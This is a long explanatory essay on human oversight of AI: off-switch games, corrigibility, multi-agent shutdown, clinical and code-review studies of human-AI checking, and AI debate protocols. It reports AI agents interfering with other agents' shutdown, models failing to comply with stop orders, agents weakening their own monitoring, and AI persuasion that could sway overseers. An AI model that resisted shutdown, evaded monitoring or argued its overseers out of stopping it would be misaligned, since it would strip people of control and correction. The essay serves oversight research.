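When communication is limited, allowing more of it can make the AI defer less. In some constructed cases, one more possible message changes the AI from always asking to hardly ever asking. The extra message lets the AI and the person coordinate better on when to act, and the best plan may then require the AI to act alone in some situations. Giving the person more information can also make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number.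 When she can see the whole number, the AI runs one type of code without asking.

Garber and colleagues do not know how often such cases arise in practice. In all of them, the extra information improves the result if both sides use it as well as possible, so they don't justify keeping overseers ignorant. But a developer should not assume that a better dashboard will make an AI more willing to stop. Limited communication is the realistic case, because a fast AI can't tell a person everything it has observed. The payoffs may also omit things the person values, such as staying in control of her own computer.

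### Learning when to ask

In the games so far, the machine calculates whether to defer. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, instead trained machines to learn from experience when to defer. At each step the machine chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can correct or stop it only if it asks and she has chosen to oversee. Both receive the same reward, with a large penalty for an unsafe action and a small one for each question and each check.

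They prove that under certain conditions, the person can't be worse off if the AI benefits by acting instead of asking. One condition is that the AI's gain from changing its own behaviour always matches the change in a measure the two share. Another is that the person gains nothing from the questions themselves. Giving both sides the same reward satisfies both conditions, but it makes the result almost automatic, since anything that helps one helps the other equally. The hard part is writing a reward that covers everything the person cares about.

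In their main experiment, a language model learned when to ask during simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. By the end it asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones. But the "human" was another trained copy of the same model, and the researchers had marked the risky steps in advance. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate when training penalises the right mistakes. A real overseer would also face dangers that nobody had marked. In this game, the overseer could do nothing if the AI didn't ask.

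### Two machines that defer only when alone

A group of machines may refuse to defer even if each one would defer on its own. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) illustrates this with two AI agents that each control one advertising campaign. A marketing manager can stop either campaign, but she sometimes makes mistakes. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60.

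Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, though it is very unsure of both. If an agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits for the manager as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Here σ and β are both 1, so the limit is 0.5, and each agent on its own would just about wait. But when both are active, an agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which it expects to lose money. It can prevent this by launching its own campaign without asking, so both agents launch. The first then expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited.

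Deference does combine safely if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, because what one agent does then makes no difference to whether the other should wait. Even a small departure from that sum can change whether an agent waits. If running both campaigns added a fixed bonus of 0.15 to their separate values, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone but not if the other had already launched.

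Agrawal and colleagues study two agents that choose at the same moment, can't communicate and answer to one person. They leave games with several overseers to later work, so their results don't yet cover how agents would treat an off-switch that a developer and a regulator hold jointly.

Experiments with existing models have had mixed results. Knecht and colleagues reported in September 2026 that, across 17 models, AI agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. Financial Express notes that these were controlled environments and do not show that the models would resist a real-world shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) found much less resistance to shutdown requests in coding tasks. Models failed to comply 0.3% to 6.4% of the time, depending on the request and the set of tasks, and 0.6% to 2.8% of the time when directly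 ordered to stop.

These rates are low for a single agent, but if 1% of the 1,200 agents in the July attack had ignored an order to stop, about 12 would have carried on.

### Accepting a shutdown the machine disagrees with

The machine in the off-switch game defers only when it calculates that deferring is better. If it has overestimated its judgement, it may bypass the switch when people most need it. The alternative is a machine that accepts a shutdown even when it is sure the shutdown is a mistake.

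Take the earlier example of a machine that is 95% confident and a person who errs 10% of the time. If the machine's confidence is justified, always waiting loses 0.5, because waiting is worth 8.5 and acting 9. If the true chance that the action is good is only 60%, always waiting gains 3, because waiting is worth 5 and acting 2. A designer should therefore prefer the machine that always waits if she thinks the chance that it is overconfident in this way is more than about 14%. If the person errs 30% of the time, that threshold rises to 71%. Unconditional deference to a poor overseer is therefore much harder to justify, unless a wrong action could do far more harm than a right one could do good.

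Nate Soares and colleagues tried to design a machine of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that introduced the term. They looked for a way to adjust the machine's goal so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. Suppose the coffee robot values delivering the coffee at 10. If it values a shutdown at 9, it has a reason to prevent one, and if it values a shutdown at 11, it has a reason to cause one. At exactly 10, it is indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that indifference was the best this approach could achieve. But an indifferent robot has no reason to protect its switch, so it might cut the switch's cable if the cable were in its way.

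In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) shows that the difficulty extends well beyond this design. He wants a machine that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about machines that meet some apparently harmless conditions. Roughly, a machine that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. A machine that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference. And the more patient the machine is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

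Useful long-term work requires patience, but patience also gives a machine more reason to prevent a future press of the off-switch. Suppose a press ten steps from now would reduce a machine's payoff by 10. If the machine values each step at 90% of the one before, it will give up at most 3.5 today to prevent the press, compared with as much as 9 if it values each step at 99% of the one before.

A machine can escape the theorems only by violating at least one of their conditions, and Thornley found none that was clearly both feasible and helpful to violate. One possibility is for the machine to leave some outcomes unranked, which differs from being indifferent between them. If the coffee robot is indifferent between delivering the coffee and shutting down, a slightly better coffee is enough to make it resist shutdown, but if it doesn't rank the two, it need not resist.

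A later proposal from Thornley uses this idea. The machine would have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. It would rather deliver two coffees in an hour than one, but it would have no preference between working for one hour and working for two hours. The main difficulty is training a machine to have these unusual preferences and still be good at its job.

Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers a stranger design, in which the AI's main goal is to shut down and it does ordinary work only while it can't reach the off-switch. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had made a similar proposal. The AI would run inside two barriers, with a simple shutdown button between them. Developers would make the inner barrier just weak enough that any AI with a worrying ability could get through it, reach the button and switch itself off. They could also tell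 the AI about a public web page that shuts it down when visited, so that an AI that gained free access to the internet would go straight to that page.

If this had worked on the agents in OpenAI's July tests, they would have stopped soon after reaching the internet, more than three days before the first leak from Hugging Face. Nobody would have had to notice or judge anything, so this is the only design here that could help an overseer who understands almost nothing about the system.

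The AI might choose a harmful way to get itself switched off, such as frightening people into pressing the button or building other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Conitzer suggests making the safe route much faster and easier than any other, but admits that developers may misjudge which abilities are dangerous. He also worries that when the AI switches itself off, the people in charge may just strengthen the inner barrier and start it again. OpenAI's restart on 7 July was a similar mistake.

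### Whom developers tell their models to obey

Unlike the robot in the game, today's chatbots do not calculate whether to defer. Their developers write long documents about how the models should behave and train the models to follow them.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should not undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it must not use deception or sabotage to avoid a shutdown. If Anthropic, a business using the model and an individual user disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. If someone steals the model, Claude should stop helping, but even then it should not resist a shutdown.

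OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of the developer who builds an application, and the developer's instructions above the user's. The versions from late 2025 forbid models from adopting self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own. An agent that works independently must also stop at a set time or when a set condition is met, unless an appropriate person lets it continue, which is the same safe default as a chip licence that expires.

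Both companies have thus made themselves the main holder of the off-switch. An official who wanted to stop a model would normally have to order the company to do it, as Lutnick did in June. This arrangement is reasonable for instructions to act, because a model that obeyed anyone claiming to be from the government would be easy to misuse. Instructions to stop are less dangerous, so a research agent could safely halt for almost anybody and wait for its developer to confirm.

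It is often unclear who may order an AI system to stop. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable way to stop the system. In four out of five of those, the missing part was legal, not technical, Financial Express reports.

Training also may not produce a model that follows a written rule, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. Conitzer adds that a model may appear to pursue the right goal in every test and still behave differently in situations the tests did not cover.

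## Doctors, reviewers and other people checking systems better than themselves

In the off-switch game, a person's veto is worth keeping only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Medicine is a good place to measure this because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers, show them a model's opinion, and count how often they correctly reject it.

### Kidney cases and GPT-5

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, difficult written cases of kidney disease. They randomly assigned 44 to work alone. The other 53 wrote down their diagnoses, read suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5, and could then change their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

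| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors working alone | 37.2% |
| Doctors in the AI group, before seeing GPT-5's suggestions | 25.4% |
| The same doctors afterwards | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

GPT-5 helped the doctors a great deal, but they would have scored about 20 points higher by copying its answers. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor accepted the correction in only 85. Of the 69 first answers that were correct, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This is weak evidence of how well doctors resist bad advice, because GPT-5 was probably right too in many of those 69 cases.

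The doctors in the AI group also gave worse first answers than the doctors who worked alone. Perhaps they thought less hard because they knew help was coming, but we can't confirm this from the trial.

Each case gave GPT-5 tidy information about a single disease, an advantage it would not have with real patients in a clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, in which AI assistance appeared safe but did not significantly reduce the number of failed treatments.

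*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) had already found a gap between the model and the doctors using it. Doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* found almost no gap when the task was deciding how to treat patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

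### Two ways to score a partnership

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments to see whether such results were typical. They compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. Because the experiments used different scales, they expressed the difference as Hedges' g, which in large samples is roughly

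g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / s,

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

Suppose people score 70 on a test, an AI scores 80, people using the AI score 76, and s is 20. The combination has a g of +0.3 compared with people alone and −0.2 compared with the AI alone. A company selling the AI could truthfully advertise that it improves people's work, even though the AI scores higher without them.

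On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Combining them improved on both when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can tell which suggestions to take, while people who are worse at it than the AI often can't. This is bad for oversight because the losses appear when the system is better than its overseer.

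Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI. They covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

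Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task.

### When the reviewer makes a good system worse

A competent reviewer can raise a system's error rate. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. A reviewer spots 60% of the errors, so she corrects 30 and misses 20. She also wrongly overturns 5% of the 950 correct answers, which adds 47.5 mistakes on average. The total is now 67.5 mistakes, an error rate of 6.75%.

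If the system errs with probability e, and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors but overturns a share f of its correct answers, the error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

She improves on the system only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, or in other words if

c/f > (1 − e)/e.

With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19. The reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, but she is only 12 times as likely. If she catches 60% of the errors, she can overturn at most 3.2% of the correct answers. If she overturns 5% of the correct answers, she has to catch more than 95% of the errors.

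| System's error rate | Error rate after her review | Most correct answers she can overturn and still help |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19% | 40% |
| 20% | 12% | 15% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 6.75% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 5.35% | 0.6% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. She helps a lot while the system is poor, but starts to do harm once its error rate drops below 7.7%. An organisation that hired her for an early version and kept her on through several upgrades might never notice that she had begun to make results worse.

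### Why she may be worth keeping anyway

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. As in the off-switch game, a person's check on the system helps only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

In the 5% example, she corrects 30 errors and adds 47.5, so she is worth having if a missed error does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong reversal. A bank that loses far more from an undetected fraud than from delaying an honest payment should keep her, even though it makes more errors with her than without her.

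The difference is much larger for an off-switch. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an AI agent's actions would be disastrous, and that the reviewer recognises only 20% of such actions and needlessly halts 1% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 actions, she causes about 100 false stops and has a 20% chance of preventing the disaster. Her review raises the share of wrong decisions from 0.01% to about 1%. But if a false stop costs $2,000 and the disaster would cost $10 million, the false stops cost about $200,000 and she prevents $2 million of damage on average.

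This assumes that she catches disastrous errors 20% of the time, which we can't infer from her record on ordinary ones. A trial with 58 doctors in Pakistan offers a little encouraging evidence. LUMS, the university that led the trial, reports that GPT-4o alone outscored the doctors using it, but that doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases. According to the lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, those cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. Doctors learn to look for such signs because missing them can kill a patient. Nobody has a comparable list of warning signs for an AI that does work its overseers don't understand.

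### Believing the machine when it is wrong

The kidney doctors rejected too much good advice. Automation bias is the opposite mistake of accepting bad advice from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists assessed mammograms with a computer's suggestions, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

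These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, included that comparison for family doctors. Thirteen Spanish doctors interviewed simulated patients, sometimes with an AI assistant's suggestions on the screen and sometimes with them hidden. Seeing the suggestions raised the doctors' accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't. With so few doctors, this difference could be due to chance.

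The 38.8% may matter more for oversight. It means that doctors often reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without seeing the AI's answer, presumably because the case was misleading. A second opinion is much less useful if the person giving it tends to get the same cases wrong as the AI.

People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. The article adds that explanations from the AI do not reliably solve this problem and can increase trust in wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found in 2026 that people gained more from an AI that gave explanations. Both findings could be true, because an explanation that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their results as long as the AI is usually right.

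Telling all overseers to be more sceptical would therefore be a mistake. More scepticism would have helped the misled radiologists, but the kidney doctors would have done better if they had trusted their system more. Both groups needed a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

### What 802 developers did when the work doubled

Unlike doctors in a trial, reviewers at work often don't have time to think about each case, because AI produces more for them to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

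The company nearly reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes, and the number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
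| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no faults, so they don't prove neglect. But if only reviews with comments caught serious faults, and they caught 60% of those in the changes they covered, the share of all serious faults caught by people would have fallen from 23% to 13%.

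He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fair evidence that the company hadn't started shipping obviously broken code, but much weaker evidence about rare and serious faults, because these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet. Reviewers still checked AI-written changes, taking about 20% longer over them than over comparable changes by the same author, but there were too many for them to keep up with.

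Open-source projects, where volunteers often do the reviewing, show a similar trend. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that project members closed most pull requests made by a person with AI help without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects related to AI research and development, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes. The rate for changes made with AI was typically eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it.

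### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who rarely does the work herself may slowly lose the ability to judge it. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that long reliance on AI erodes the skills developers need to evaluate and debug its output. If the reviewer in the 5% example went from catching 60% of errors to catching 40%, the error rate after her review would rise from 6.75% to 7.75%, and nobody would notice without testing her.

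*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a 2026 article about doctors, is more optimistic. It points out that specialists find more precancerous growths during a colonoscopy when AI assists them. That benefits patients, but it shows how well doctors perform with the AI's help. An overseer has to notice when the AI is wrong, which depends on what she could do without it. There is little evidence on this, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their averages don't show how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

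### When the AI argues back

A person deciding whether to halt an AI might ask it to explain what it is doing, and it might talk her out of stopping it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are. In the first experiment, members of the public rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had weeks to prepare, and there were cash prizes for the best.

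The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI still did better after the researchers let debaters practise against it and study what it would have said in their place. It also raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did. People who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something neutral, while those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

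The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders had made things up.

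Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI could persuade the people who audit it, but they didn't test this. Their subjects were survey participants with no logs to consult and little at stake, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A trained investigator should be harder to mislead, but she may have to judge claims she can't check about a system that is much better informed than a debater.

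The experiment suggests some simple precautions. An overseer could limit the AI to short, slow answers when it defends its own conduct, and the decision could include someone who has seen only the records and never talked to the AI. Waiting is less useful because whoever holds the off-switch usually has to decide the same day, and the AI's effect took much longer to fade. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

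### How a human in charge can make a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, used evidence of this kind to criticize the many policies that let a government agency use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it or controls the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that if people can't do this job as intended, the condition backfires because it shields the algorithm from scrutiny without fixing its flaws.

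A benefits office might use software that wrongly refuses some claims, and give an official two minutes to review each refusal. If she nearly always approves them, the office can answer complaints about the software by saying that a person made the decision. The official gets the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of catching, and the office has less reason to repair the software. The EU's duty of human oversight for high-risk AI is open to the same criticism if companies treat it as a formality.

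Whether an imperfect reviewer is better than none depends on what would happen without her. If the office would use the software anyway, it makes sense to compare the software with and without the official, and she may prevent some injustices. But if the office was allowed to use the software because she would review it, the right comparison is with not using it at all, and she may be enabling far more errors than she corrects.

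Green's argument implies that whoever relies on the official should have to show that she catches errors under ordinary working conditions. It doesn't establish that she should be removed.

### Training, selective review and planted errors

Training is the most popular remedy. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of it, including how to recognise when the AI is wrong. Those using GPT-4o scored 71%, against 43% for those using ordinary online resources. The gain was far bigger than Goh and colleagues found, but the Pakistani doctors started from a much lower score and used a newer model. Because both groups had the training, the trial can't show how much of the gain was due to it.

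Changing how the doctor and the AI work together can also help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had each of them assess a case separately before the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 82% to 85% this way, compared with 75% using conventional resources and 87% for the AI alone. But the AI's assessment was not always independent. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, all three of her diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This is a reason to get an AI's second opinion before telling it your own.

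Reviewing fewer cases can work better than reviewing them all. The system described earlier makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose it can flag 100 doubtful cases that contain 30 of those errors. If the same reviewer checks only these, she corrects 18 errors and wrongly overturns 3.5 correct answers. The overall error rate falls to about 3.6%, whereas reviewing everything raised it to 6.75%. The other 900 cases have an error rate of only 2.2%, so reviewing them would on average do more harm than good.

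Selective review also gives her more time for each case. But a system that is confidently wrong or hiding something won't flag the cases that matter most, so people should choose some cases by how much damage an error could do and others at random. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read.

An organisation can measure how good its reviewers are by planting errors among the real cases and counting how many they catch. A reviewer who finds 30 of 50 planted errors has a catch rate of about 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. Her decisions on cases known to be correct provide the other number in the formula. Planted errors also keep her alert when real ones are so rare that she might go a year without seeing one.

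But someone has to invent the planted errors, and they may be easier to recognise than the ones a more capable AI would make. A reviewer who catches every error her colleagues can think of has shown that she can check work at their level. The test can't measure how well she would catch mistakes that none of them could have devised.

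## Debate: two strong systems argue before a weaker judge

If an AI makes mistakes that a human reviewer can't see, another AI of the same ability might find them and point them out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed making this a contest. Two equally capable AI systems argue in front of a person who knows less than either, and she decides which one has told the truth.

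### How a debate works

The judge asks two copies of a model a question. Each copy gives its answer, then the two take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge chooses the copy that gave her the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the developer trains the model by having it play against itself many times. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

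In one example, two copies of a system debate where to go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows a single line of argument, in which each reply attacks the weakest point of the one before, and never sees a full list of points for and against each place. The copies may also agree from the start, although most experiments make them defend opposite answers.

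The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of its story, while its opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim is true, both copies do best by being honest, and the judge gets reliable answers to questions she couldn't answer herself. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for real people and models.

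### One false payment among 1,024

Suppose an AI agent has made 1,024 payments for a company and reports a total of $51,200. It actually spent $52,100. The agent recorded payment 700 as $50, but the bank paid out $950. The judge has time to look up only one payment at the bank.

One AI, the claimant, defends the report, and another, the challenger, disputes it. In each round the claimant splits the disputed total into two halves. The judge checks that the halves add up, and the challenger says which half is wrong.

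| Payments in dispute | Claimed total | First half | Second half | Half the challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | $51,200 | $25,900 | $25,300 | Second |
| 513–1,024 | $25,300 | $12,450 | $12,850 | First |
| 513–768 | $12,450 | $6,380 | $6,070 | Second |
| 641–768 | $6,070 | $2,990 | $3,080 | First |
| 641–704 | $2,990 | $1,560 | $1,430 | Second |
| 673–704 | $1,430 | $790 | $640 | Second |
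| 689–704 | $640 | $370 | $270 | Second |
| 697–704 | $270 | $150 | $120 | First |
| 697–700 | $150 | $70 | $80 | Second |
| 699–700 | $80 | $30 | $50 | Second |

Only payment 700 is now in dispute. The judge looks it up, finds $950, and the challenger wins. She has done ten additions and checked one record. A debate over a million payments would take 20 rounds.

Different lies would not have saved the claimant, because whenever two halves add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong and the challenger can dispute it. If the original total had been right, the claimant could have given the true figure every time, and the bank's record would have confirmed the last one. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below some huge number, and there the judge finishes by checking whether a single number is prime.

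The method needs a challenger that knows which half is wrong and a record that nobody has tampered with. If the agent could edit the bank's record, the judge would trust a forgery and pick the wrong winner. Two of OpenAI's agents have weakened or removed their own monitoring, so whoever holds the off-switch should insist on records that the AI can't reach.

### What the theory proves

In the payments example, the judge does far less work than calculating the answer would take. The main theorem in the 2018 paper shows how large this difference can be.

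An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both players play perfectly.

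Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play, in a debate with a polynomial number of turns, gives the correct answer. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where the x's are the debaters' statements in order, and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning yes. In words, the claimant has an opening statement such that, whatever the challenger replies, the claimant has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes.

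Without help, such a judge could answer only the questions in P, which she can solve herself in polynomial time. If one AI offered her evidence and nobody challenged it, she could settle the questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with evidence she can check in polynomial time. With debate, she could settle the questions in PSPACE, which almost all computer scientists believe is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

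The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and don't collude. It also assumes that the judge applies her rule without error, however persuasive or tiring the debate is, and that the question has an exact answer that comes down to something she can check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy for debates with human judges.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its version, an honest debater can win with limited computing power, even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large computer program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

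### When neither side can find the flaw

The challenger in the payments example knew which half was wrong, but in 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that a challenger can know a claim is false and still be unable to find the false part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is hard to factor.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret primes of similar size, and the claimant says that it is prime. The claimant divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both sides know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so one of the ten assertions must be false. The challenger would have to factor the number to find out which one, and factoring it is so difficult that a widely used encryption system relies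 on that difficulty. The challenger can only guess, and after six rounds of picking one range in ten, it has a one-in-a-million chance of still being on the right track, so the claimant wins even though it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

An AI might defend a dangerous plan with a safety argument of 2,000 steps. The challenger could be right that the plan was dangerous and still lose because it couldn't name the faulty step. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem, and such arguments have appeared in experiments.

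### Asking for probabilities instead

In prover-estimator debate, one system (the prover) breaks its claim into parts, and its opponent (the estimator) gives the probability that each part is true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that part until a person judges the last piece. If the prover named the right direction, its reward is larger the further off the probability was.

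Suppose a claim has 100 parts, exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The challenger can give each part a probability of 99% and still be certain the whole claim is false. If the claimant picks a part and says 99% is too low, it will usually be right, but the challenger was off by only one percentage point, so the claimant earns almost nothing. To earn more, the claimant would have to know which part is false, and its own obfuscation hides that from it too.

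The drawback is that debate becomes useful only for arguments that don't depend on a few details. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps, a single error overturns it, and ρ is 100.

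Mathematical proofs are fragile in this way, and so are many arguments about containing an AI. If an argument says that an agent can't escape because all 100 ways out are locked, it fails if even one is open. The protocol offers little help with such an argument because it either rejects it, even if it is correct, or needs about as many debates as the argument has steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to err toward rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. For an off-switch, this is the safer error if the claimant is arguing to keep the AI running, because the mistake is then an unnecessary stop. If the claimant were arguing for a stop, the same error would mean failing to stop the AI when it should be stopped.

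The protocol has other drawbacks. It guarantees good results only on average, so individual debates can still go wrong, and the challenger's winning strategy depends on what the claimant does. The proven upper bound on the challenger's computation grows with q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each round. Going from two parts to ten multiplies that bound by about 84 million, so a real debate would have to split claims into a few parts at a time. Three additional authors found and fixed an error in the first preprint's main theorem, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

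*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger guarantees for the same kind of argument. The challenger can win immediately by showing that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise, the challenger picks one part at random to dispute, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure.

Suppose a debater falsely claims that most of 99 papers support some assumption. If it says that 66 do, at least 17 of those must be wrong, so a challenger who checks one at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If it says that only 50 do, just one may be wrong, and a random check finds it 2% of the time. The difference grows in a debate with several levels. A challenger with a one-in-four chance at each of three levels needs about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of exposing the false claim, compared with about 374,000 if its chance at each level is one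 in fifty.

In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. All these proofs assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly.

### Hidden texts and real gaps in skill

To test debate, researchers need a judge who is weaker than the debaters. They can withhold information from the judge or choose one with less ability. The 2018 experiment withheld most of a picture. Two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a simple image classifier. Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the judge sided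 with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit.

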